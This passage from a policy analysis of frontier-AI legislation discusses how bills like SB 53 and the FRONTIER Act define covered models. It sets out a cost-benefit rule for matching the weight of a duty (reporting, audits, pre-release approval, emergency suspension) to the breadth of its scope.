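The choice of label makes little difference in a statute that defines its terms. SB 53 would cover the same models if it called them "large models" instead of "frontier models". "Frontier" can also be defined broadly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) applies it to leading general and specialised models, and to agents and robots built on them, with no compute threshold. A leading protein-design model could qualify under that definition, though no American frontier law would cover it. The label probably matters most before drafting starts, when it influences which harms legislators hear about.

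### Tiers, exemptions and the weight of a duty

Much of the dispute over cost disappears if the law gives different companies different duties. Arnold and Bernardo say that debates too often focus on whether a threshold burdens some class of company, when lawmakers could keep the threshold and give that class lighter duties or an exemption. They suggest a law could use several definitions, one for each group of duties.

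They also suggest releasing a model from some duties if it has fallen out of use, or if months of deployment have shown that it does not add materially to a particular risk. This would help with old models that stay above a fixed threshold forever. Deployment evidence works better for common harms such as fraud, which would show up within months, than for rare ones. A model might go three years without helping anyone build a weapon because nobody capable of building one had tried.

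The same comments distinguish paperwork requirements from rules against specific dangers. If a company releases five nearly identical models, one report can cover them all. But a rule against a specific danger may have to cover distilled and modified copies too, because otherwise people could avoid the rule by using one.

This points to a general relationship between how heavy a duty is and how many models it should cover. Let *p* be the chance that a model in some group is dangerous, *B* the harm the duty would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the duty if it isn't. Covering the group is worthwhile when:

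*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Suppose a law requires developers to file a report that costs $50,000 and prevents $10 million of harm when the model is dangerous. The requirement is worthwhile if at least one in about 200 covered models is dangerous. Now suppose the law instead requires government approval before release, which costs a safe developer $50 million in delays and prevents $500 million of harm from a dangerous model. At least one in 11 covered models would have to be dangerous, so the law should cover a much narrower set of models.

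The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on *B*. If approval would prevent $50 billion of harm, it is worthwhile even if only about one model in 1,000 is dangerous. People who expect catastrophes can therefore consistently want both heavy duties and a broad scope, and people who think catastrophes are unlikely can object to both.

*Certified Safe* (2024) examines one of the heaviest possible duties, a requirement that developers get approval before building a frontier model and again before deploying it. Every covered developer would have to wait for approval, even those with harmless models. A power to suspend, by contrast, places little burden on a safe developer until an official uses it.

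| Duty | If the law covers a safe model | If the law misses a dangerous model | Scope that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a report | Some wasted paperwork | Officials may learn of the danger late | Broad |
| Pass a yearly audit | A regular cost that a small company may struggle to pay | No outsider has to check the safeguards | Narrower, or limited by company size |
| Get approval before release | A delay for every model | The public gets a model that no official has examined | Narrow, with a way to add dangerous models |
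| Obey an emergency suspension | Little, unless an official makes a mistake | The government may be unable to stop it | Broad, with strict grounds and quick court review |

Mistakes in the definition do more harm under a suspension power (the last row) than under a reporting duty (the first row), whether the definition is too broad or too narrow. A company that files an unnecessary report loses a few days of work, but a start-up whose only product is wrongly suspended could fail within weeks. If the definition leaves out a dangerous model, a government with only a reporting law misses a report, while a government that relies on its suspension power can't suspend the model.

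Unlike the approach in the table, the FRONTIER Act limits its suspension power to frontier developers, so the Secretary of Commerce could not stop an imminently dangerous model from a company below the compute threshold. Extending the power to any general-purpose model would add no routine paperwork for small developers. But it would let officials threaten more companies, so Congress would have good reason to require strong evidence and a prompt hearing.

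A government that lacks a suitable legal power may use one designed for something else. CSIS points out that no authority could have made Anthropic withhold Mythos in April. The export controls the federal government used in June barred only people who were not American citizens, and nationality is a poor predictor of who would misuse a model.
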